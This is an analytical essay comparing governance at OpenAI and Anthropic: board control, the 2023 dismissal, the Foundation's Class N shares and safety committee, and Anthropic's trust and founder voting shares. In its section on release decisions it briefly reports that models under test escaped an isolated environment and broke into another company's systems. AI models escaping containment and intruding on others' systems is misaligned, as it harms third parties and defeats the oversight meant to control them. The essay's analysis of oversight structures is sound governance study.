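In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

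WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately stated its reasons in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The board had also failed to foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

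That last phrase means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss Altman; it may still have had good grounds to. An accurate statement of the board's reasons doesn't prove that the reasons were true, and the summary doesn't say whether Altman misled anyone. The committee and the new board, not the lawyers, declared "full confidence" in Altman.

OpenAI never released the full report, as OODAloop (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check whether the summary's conclusions follow from the interviews. The firm's client was also a committee of two directors who owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. Zilis was more critical, testifying that her greatest concern was the firm's failure, as she saw it, to tell the public what had really happened. She is not a neutral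 observer, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children.

Some of the alleged lack of candour concerned safety procedures, including the review of GPT-4 Turbo. A board can distrust what its chief executive says about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous, and the wording of WilmerHale's finding about safety seems to allow for this. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher". So the dismissal concerned information that the board would need in a dispute over whether to release a model, although it was not itself such a dispute.

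### Was the board powerless, careless or wrong?

Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon republished, made the most extreme case that the board was powerless, alleging that Altman and Microsoft forced out a majority of the directors and installed "compliant allies". The outcome fits the milder claim that the board's formal control meant little in practice. Three directors with a legal majority gave up their decision, and two of them also gave up their seats, because staff and capital could go elsewhere. The claim that Microsoft simply took over fits less well, because Microsoft's candidates were not appointed and D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board.

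Others blame the board's preparation. Fortune (2023) described the board at the time as small and inexperienced, and much of the later testimony supports this. Its worst mistake was probably choosing Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but the directors had not got her to agree to defend the decision, and by Toner's account she had wanted the board to "legitimize" it before she would serve. Field reports Toner's complaint that Murati held back to see which side would win, without realising that her own support could decide the matter. Murati's own explanation was that the board hadn't followed a trustworthy process. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

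A full explanation on the Friday, backed by Murati, might have kept many employees from signing the letter. It might also have satisfied Shear, and perhaps Nadella, whose first question was whether there had been fraud or other serious misconduct. But it would not have made the share sale less valuable, and Microsoft could still have hired anyone who wanted to leave. Poor preparation seems to explain why the revolt was so fast and nearly unanimous, while the outside options explain why the directors had so little leverage once it began. The evidence can't separate these causes further, because nobody knows how the staff would have reacted to a well-run dismissal.

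On a third reading, the board was mistaken and its defeat was a sound correction. The unchecked memo and the lack of a hearing for Altman support this view. So does Murati's testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", since a non-profit board does not serve the mission well by wrecking its organisation over a matter it never investigated properly.

The letter is poor evidence that the board was mistaken, because most of its signers had not seen the case against Altman. Murati had seen it, and at the trial she stood by her criticisms and said the problems continued after his return. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a non-profit board cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He spoke on the assumption that Musk's lawyers could prove their facts.

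The pressure that reversed the dismissal came from people who had no control rights and mostly didn't know the directors' reasons. It would have worked just as well against a board that was right, so the reversal should not reassure anyone relying on a mission body, even if this board was wrong.

### What one case can show

OpenAI's board had a majority in favor of dismissing the chief executive, three members without equity, sole power over appointments and no investor veto, yet its decision was reversed in less than a week. This case shows that formal control is not sufficient for effective control. Anyone assessing a body meant to protect a company's mission should also ask whether staff are about to sell shares, whether a rich corporate partner could hire them, and whether someone credible has agreed to run the company if the chief executive leaves.

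The case can't show how often boards lose such confrontations. OpenAI in 2023 had an unusually popular chief executive, a share sale under way and an investor able to consider a $25 billion rescue. A company with none of these might have accepted a dismissal after a few days of complaints. Selection also biases the evidence, because outsiders hear more about boards that act and fail than about those that act quietly or decide not to try.

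The events of that week do not establish governance drift on their own. The non-profit kept its legal powers, and a board that gives way once may recover its authority. Whether the shift lasted depends on who joined the board afterwards, what those directors were willing to do, and how the rules later changed, though rule changes may not address what went wrong in 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. Altman's dismissal would have met that threshold, since all three non-employee directors at the time voted for it.

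## Legal documents: the OpenAI Foundation's control of the for-profit company

The non-profit whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. But it no longer runs the business itself, and the company's directors have to put the mission first only on safety and security matters. How much power the non-profit lost depends heavily on which earlier arrangement one uses for comparison.

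### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders registered it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shares and therefore no shareholders. OpenAI (2017) included the certificate of incorporation in a filing with California's charity regulator. According to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees, the charter's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Delaware's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity".

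In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, investors' profits were capped at 100 times the amount they invested, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment had earned $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received the other $2 billion.

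OpenAI announced at the same time that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and that only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees. These rules covered stakes in OpenAI but not in its customers or suppliers, so a director with a large investment in a supplier and no stake in OpenAI could have voted on every decision.

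The non-profit's board managed the subsidiary directly, so there was no separate commercial board to appoint. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above investors' returns. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

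### The plan to end non-profit control

Investors reportedly disliked this arrangement after the events of November 2023. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* attributes the plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 to their concerns. Under that plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the non-profit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The non-profit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, with a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion. This would have been governance drift by almost any definition, because the non-profit would have permanently lost its control of the company soon after using it.

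Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024 and later hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Lawfare reports that the company announced on 5 May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and attributed the decision to talks with both offices and civic leaders.

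Under the revised plan, the non-profit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*. In a letter ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so. Critics replied that the power to appoint directors doesn't determine their duties. Not For Private Gain argued that month that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gives them one. Even if the non-profit appointed every director, the board could therefore lawfully put other interests ahead of the mission.

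The power to appoint directors can also serve purposes that have little to do with a mission. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the non-profit special voting rights to defend against a takeover bid by Musk. Founders often use such rights to entrench themselves. After the reversal, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future non-profit board could in theory dismiss the company's leaders again, but described this as extremely unlikely because Altman now had much tighter control of that board.

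### The October 2025 settlement

The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Microsoft could also have blocked the deal. It agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The comparison below mostly follows Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
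|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's power over the business | Direct management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of the commercial board; veto on safety decisions |
| Priority of the mission over profit | All decisions | None | Safety and security decisions only |
| Non-profit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Non-profit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
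| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the non-profit | The charity's own work | The Foundation's powers, plus the 20 conditions |

### How the Class N shares work

The Foundation controls the commercial board through a special class of stock, the Class N shares. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the commercial directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. It also gives the Foundation's board the power to remove them, but does not call that power "sole." Not For Private Gain notes that, under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's *Our structure* mentions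 only the Foundation's power to replace directors.

Shareholders would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. At the time of the conversion, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the threshold counts all of them, the Foundation's opponents would need about 67 of the 74 percentage points it doesn't own. That would require Microsoft's votes and more than four fifths of the votes held by employees and other investors.

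Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the commercial board. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. Investors therefore can't install a director of their own, but they can remove one they consider too devoted to the mission, and that possibility might make some directors more accommodating to investors.

The Foundation has several protections against losing its position. The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the company's stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N rights. The company also needs approval to issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. Class B shares used in acquisitions are exempt, and issuing them could presumably dilute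 the Foundation's ordinary stake.

If the arrangement ends, it will therefore most likely be with the Foundation's agreement. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Surrendering the shares is not explicitly listed, but it would probably count as a change of control. The notice must contain all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it.

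Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, but this right does not include a veto. To stop the Foundation's directors from giving away its power, the attorney general might have to persuade a court that doing so would breach their duties.

The conversion made the non-profit's power to dismiss Altman less direct. Its board could dismiss him itself in 2023, but the decision now belongs to the for-profit company's board and, according to Shopifreaks, requires a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors who sit on both boards, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight votes, and any three of those directors could prevent it.

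The Foundation could get around this rule by changing the for-profit company's board. If an ordinary majority of the Foundation's board is enough to remove the company's directors, six of its 11 members could replace Altman's defenders with people willing to dismiss him. Those six could include the two who serve only on the Foundation's board, so they would need only four directors who sit on both boards, instead of six. Anyone attempting this would still face the same staff and business partners who reversed the 2023 dismissal.

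### Selling the stake without losing control

The Class N shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's 26%, so the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still appoint the board. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, present this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* as a risk that future investors should know about. It might also help the mission, because the Foundation could spend the money on its charitable work without losing that power.

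However, selling its ordinary shares would weaken the Foundation's control. Currently, removing a director whom the Foundation supports requires about nine tenths of the other shareholders' votes. If the Foundation had no ordinary shares, it would require only two thirds. The Foundation might also no longer hold enough stock to sue over neglect of the mission. As jeanne-s notes in a comparison of the two companies' governance, stockholders large enough to sue usually have a financial reason not to. The Foundation is the obvious exception, as long as it remains a large stockholder.

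At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that this total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of the holding.

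An organisation with this much money in one company has a reason to protect that company's share price, even if none of the organisation's directors owns shares. The Foundation's warrant strengthens that incentive. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

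### The rule on safety decisions

On most questions, the commercial directors balance profit against the mission, like the directors of any PBC. On safety and security issues, the charter requires them to consider only the mission. Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and delaying its release would cost OpenAI $2 billion. The directors would have to ignore the $2 billion when deciding whether to delay.

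The rule may be easier to get around in practice, because the charter does not define safety and security and somebody has to decide which issues count. Lobbying, for example, is not explicitly covered, although a company's profits and its mission can easily conflict over a proposed safety law.

A director can also turn a financial argument into one about the mission by claiming that losing the $2 billion would let a less careful rival take the lead. The *OpenAI Charter*, a statement of principles separate from the corporate charter, offers some support for this, since technical leadership is one of its principles. But long-term safety is another, and the document also includes OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and help it instead. The attorneys general made the commercial company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain doubts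 that the promise to stop competing is legally binding, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can overrule the commercial company on safety. It oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and can require measures to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

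The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the commercial company. California's attorney general was to receive a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a release, but not which other decisions need its approval.

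The committee's chair must belong to the Foundation's board, not the commercial one. Zico Kolter, who has chaired it since before the conversion, may attend all meetings of the commercial board and its committees. He receives the same regular information as the commercial directors, plus anything else they get about safety. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this access would matter at least as much as the veto, because an uninformed committee would mostly approve what managers propose. But the access doesn't necessarily make Kolter better informed than the commercial directors, so managers who misled them could mislead him too. The 2023 directors believed Altman had misled them.

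The Foundation can also get information by asking for access to OpenAI's research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right is unusually strong, but using it well would take people with time to investigate. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that the committee consists of part-time directors.

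Both attorneys general required OpenAI to have at least two Foundation-only directors, including Kolter, within a year of the conversion. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the number to two. The required number doesn't increase as the board grows. Two directors would have been 25% of the eight-member board that OpenAI listed after the conversion, but they are 18% of the current 11-member board.

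California's conditions require a majority of the commercial company's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The commercial board decides who meets this test. The conditions don't include the 2019 limits on directors' financial stakes.

### Who decides on a release

An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker explains. Altman or a designated alternative then makes the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. By that point, managers have normally examined the model in far more detail than the committee can and have a commercial reason to go ahead.

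Some evidence suggests that the committee intervenes anyway. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation has some effective control over releases. It would be much stronger if Kolter had identified the models or said how long the delays lasted, because waiting two weeks for test results is a far smaller burden on a company than abandoning a launch.

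As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its written procedure to reflect the settlement. The procedure comes from the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that OpenAI last updated in April 2025 and that does not mention that there are now two organisations or that the committee can halt a release. OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, but it omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to update the older framework.

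A veto over releases may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of those models was unreleased, and nobody had yet needed to decide whether to release it. The committee oversees both development and deployment and can require safeguards at either stage, but only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

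### Enforceable terms or weaker control?

The argument that the settlement strengthened non-profit control is mainly about enforcement. Before 2025, an attorney general who thought the non-profit was neglecting its mission would have had to rely on the general duties of a charity's directors. The settlement added a contract with numbered conditions, and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes about them. OpenAI cannot end the contract without California's consent. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year and senior managers every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

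Even critics credit OpenAI's regulators for this. According to the Not For Private Gain campaign, the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more actively than before, although they now have authority over less of the business. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, called the loss of exclusive non-profit control over AGI "poignant" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, but considered the settlement far better than OpenAI's first proposal, which he described as "flagrant misappropriation".

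However, comparison with the December 2024 plan makes the new structure look better for the non-profit, because that plan would have left it with almost no control. Compared with the 2019 structure, the non-profit gave up direct management of the company and its claim to govern AGI, and the mission now takes priority only on safety and security.

The conversion also removed the profit caps. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates that it transferred hundreds of billions of dollars away from the non-profit. Whether it did depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the caps would have allowed investors and employees a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the details), and ignore the non-profit's old 2% stake, the warrant and any dilution. If the company eventually produced $1.2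 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion from a 26% stake. If it produced $5 trillion, the figures would be $4 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The non-profit does better under the new terms if the total is below about $1.35 trillion. It does far worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

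The caps on investors' returns also affected control, though less directly. An investor who had reached the cap would have gained nothing by pressing OpenAI to grow faster or take more risks. But with a cap of 100 times the investment, most investors would have had plenty to gain for years, so removing it probably affects the distribution of profits more than the pressure on the board today.

The overlapping boards are a more immediate problem. Before the conversion, OpenAI had one board with a duty to one mission. Afterwards, seven of the same eight people also owed duties to a company with ordinary shareholders. A director may have to approve a fundraising plan for the company and then decide, on behalf of the Foundation, whether the people who wrote the plan should keep their seats. Not For Private Gain argues that if the overlapping directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's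 power over appointments becomes almost meaningless and mainly protects the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a fully separate Foundation board would know less about the company and might repeat the confrontation of 2023. But the settlement's main remedy for divided loyalties seems unlikely to change how directors vote, since it is a yearly training session given by outside lawyers and the commercial company's own chief compliance officer.

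Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at Loyola Law School and UCLA, accepts parts of both arguments. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also cautioned that companies don't have to publish very much, so it is hard to know how well they are governed.

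The documents support a finding of partial drift. Compared with the 2019 structure, the non-profit has lost authority over most commercial decisions, apparently permanently, but it still appoints the directors and has gained better-defined rights over safety. Counting board seats would have missed this drift, because the conversion left almost the same people in charge but changed the interests they had to serve.

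OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing, which may soon put the terms under pressure again. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. The memorandum makes no exception for a listing, so the Foundation would still have to approve any reduction in its Class N rights and notify California's attorney general 21 days before doing so. But the public would not receive that notice, so outsiders might first learn of the change from the prospectus.

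## Legal documents: Anthropic's trust, founders and share classes

When Anthropic went public, its mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, kept its main power, which is to elect four of the seven directors, as the original plan promised. But the listing also gave the seven co-founders a majority of the votes on almost all other shareholder matters. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the biggest formal threat to the trust is Anthropic's own leaders and staff rather than outside investors.

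### The 2023 design

Anthropic's Series A documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers turned the committee into a trust. When the Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that Class T shares would let the trust elect and remove a growing number of directors. The number depended on the time elapsed and the money the company had raised, but the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. By October 2026, ahead of that deadline, it had the right to fill four of seven seats. This is modest evidence against drift, because investors could have used their power to amend the arrangement while the trust was still weak. The 2023 changes also let Series C and later investors elect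 one director on their own.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees elect their own successors, "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when announcing a later appointment. Terms last one year, so the trustees can easily replace a colleague by not re-electing them, whether that person has stopped doing the work or keeps objecting.

The trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic gave an example of the trustees' intended role, which was to make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market above everything else.

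The 2023 terms gave the trust only advance notice of important company decisions, but some accounts describe it as able to block them, including Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. To stop a decision, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace the directors who refused. They could do that before a planned merger, which takes months, but might struggle to do it in time for a model release that managers want to make the following week.

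### Changing the trust without its consent

Morley and colleagues explain that the arrangement could be amended in three ways in 2023. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating largely with their own appointees. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could vote for a change under the failsafe.

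Anthropic's announcement did not say how large that majority had to be. If the rule were two thirds, stockholders with just over a third of the votes could save the trust. If it were 90%, just over a tenth would be enough. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the failsafe was meant for emergencies or was something a few big investors could use whenever they liked. A critic who could find only three public sources of information about the trust raised this problem in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

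A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, discusses whether the right of the company and some stockholders to enforce the trust might be a loophole. This right is less dangerous than the failsafe, because enforcing a trust normally means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms, while the failsafe lets stockholders change those terms. Enforcement could still be uncomfortable for the trustees, since their duty is to combine profit with the mission and an investor could accuse them of neglecting profit.

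### The September 2026 charter

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. One change reduced the trust's 1,000 Class T shares to one. This didn't affect the trust's power, because the class elects the same directors however many shares it has.

The charter gave investors fewer special powers than some earlier versions had. It no longer gave a conditional veto to the director elected by preferred shareholders. loops found that this director kept one formal power: certain issues of new stock, such as a new employee share plan, triggered existing holders' protections against dilution unless the director approved them. The director may have had other powers under a private agreement with investors.

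The charter protected the trust well. Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The trust was also entitled to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares changed hands.

loops identified one more possible weakness. The charter mentioned a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust was a party, and since that agreement was secret, it might have restricted whom the trust could appoint. Start-ups commonly use such agreements to settle who fills which board seat, and they usually end when the company lists its shares. But while this one was in force, the charter alone could not show how free the trustees were.

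### Five classes of shares

The larger change came with the listing. In September Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give the co-founders collective control of most votes, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports. The company filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November and sold shares later that month. The third amendment to the prospectus did not change the division of power between the trust and the founders.

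The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's account of it. "General votes" are those put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
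| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The trust's and the founders' powers apply to different votes, so adding them together makes no sense. Class T shareholders vote only on who fills the trust's four seats, and Class F shareholders have no vote on those seats.

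The trust's directors and the founders can block each other on some decisions. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so the trust's directors could refuse to propose one, and the founders could vote down one that the directors proposed. But dismissing the chief executive or delaying a model needs only a board majority. The trust's directors could do either by four votes to three, and the founders could not use their 50.1% of the shareholder vote to stop them.

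Outside investors lost their only reserved seat, which preferred shareholders had filled by themselves before the listing. After the listing, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters article, Class A and Class F shareholders vote together to fill that seat and the seats held by Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president. Class F has more than half of those votes, so the founders can normally decide all three elections. The trust had four of the seven seats both before and after, so counting its seats would not reveal that control of the other three moved from a mix of common shareholders and investors to the founders.

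Anthropic's largest partners hold Class N stock, which has no vote. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it becomes Class A stock and gains a vote. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has set aside another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of its stock, for a Public Benefit Fund, which can use them to support charities or advance the mission in other ways. The fund can't vote these shares, which slightly outnumber the 825 million offered to the public.

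A partner without votes can still push for growth through its contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out. Directors who wanted to delay a model would have to consider whether the delay might cost Anthropic some of that money, and no share class protects them from that pressure.

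### What being a controlled company allows

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust has the right to elect most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article. Anthropic has used the exemptions that come with this status to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

A body created to oversee management has therefore made it legally possible for the president, who is also the chief executive's sister, to help choose directors. How much this matters depends on how the trustees find candidates. The committee has little influence over the trustees' four seats if they search on their own, but if they mostly consider names the committee suggests, the president helps select the people who supervise her. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent of management, since both of its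 initial members hold seats that the trust fills.

### How the founders' share votes

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can outvote all holders of Class A stock. No co-founder can do this alone, unlike at companies where one founder holds the controlling shares.

If there is no majority among the founders, Class F votes split in the same proportion as Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six divide three against three on a shareholder proposal, and 60% of Class A votes are in favour. Class F then contributes 30.06 percentage points to the yes side and Class A contributes 29.94, for a total of 60%. Outside shareholders have full influence over the result only when the founders are deadlocked, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question if all seven founders vote.

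A deadlock would also roughly double the weight of each Class A vote, including those that Dario Amodei controls on behalf of others. Rijo reports that two charities have given him irrevocable proxies, which permanently allow him to vote their Anthropic shares. Someone who gives shares to charity normally gives up the votes, but a proxy like this can let the donor keep them.

The founders' voting power is also much larger than their stake. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million Class A shares. Together they would own roughly 10% of the company, if 846.8 million shares are about 5%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but they would still have 50.1% of the general votes through Class F. Each could give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say in those votes.

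The pledge weakens the founders' financial motive to put profit first but doesn't remove it. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic estimated before the offering, 240 million shares would be worth about $17 billion to $19 billion, and a fifth of that is more than $3 billion. Founders who want their donations to do a lot of good also have a reason to want a high share price, even if they keep none of the money.

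### Who can abolish the trust

The agreements that govern the trust and Founder LLC became public as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the prospectus. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This makes the Class E shares important. They pay nothing and give holders a vote on very little, but according to Popular AI they let employees vote on specified protections, the most valuable of which is presumably the trust's position.

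An attempt to abolish the trust might begin with the trust's four directors voting to shelve a profitable model for a year. The other three directors would object, and five of the seven founders would decide to get rid of the trust.

Their first idea is to delete Class T from the charter. In Delaware the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the board rejects this one by four votes to three. Even if one of the four directors changed sides, an amendment removing Class T's special rights would generally also need that class's approval, and the trust owns the only Class T share.

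The founders therefore have to use the override. Suppose it requires the Class F share plus three quarters of the Class E votes, and that 8,000 employees have one vote each. These numbers are illustrative, not the terms of the agreement. Five of the seven founders are a majority, so Founder LLC votes yes. The employees vote next, and 6,000 of them must agree.

If 6,100 employees agree, the override succeeds. Depending on the proposal, the trust either loses its right to elect directors or gets new trustees. In both cases, the four directors can then be replaced and the model released. If only 5,900 agree, the trust survives and the model is not released, even though most founders and nearly three quarters of the staff wanted the opposite. Outside shareholders have no influence on either result. If only three founders had wanted abolition, Founder LLC would have voted no, and the employees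 would have had no influence either.

Under the original idea of a supermajority of all stockholders, investors would have a real say in the trust's future, which they don't have if the founders and employees decide it alone. If abolition needed 75% of general votes, the founders' share would supply 50.1 percentage points and Class A would have to supply the other 24.9, about half of its 49.9. At 85%, about seven tenths of the Class A votes would have to favour abolition.

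Employees may be a good safeguard against founders who act for selfish reasons. Many people join Anthropic because they care about AI safety, and they know far more about its models than an outside shareholder does. But employees are a worse safeguard when their own interests are at stake. At OpenAI in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees (over 90%) signed the letter against the board within three days of Altman's dismissal, which would easily be enough to pass the imaginary vote above.

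The comparison has limits. OpenAI's staff were trying to save a popular chief executive's job and, in many cases, a pending share sale. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its employees don't need a special sale to cash out, though they can see the price fall after unpopular decisions. Abolishing a trust is also a more deliberate act than signing a letter during a crisis.

The group of employees who can vote will also change over time. People who leave to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock, according to Rijo. This stops rivals' employees from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also removes the votes of people who quit in protest and join another AI company. Managers can influence who votes, even without intending to, because they decide whom to hire and dismiss.

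The threat of an override may matter more to the trustees than an actual override. Before dismissing Dario Amodei, they would have to ask whether the remaining founders and the staff would accept the decision. OpenAI's directors should have asked the same question in 2023, but the staff there could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's staff may also be able to end the dispute legally and keep their jobs.

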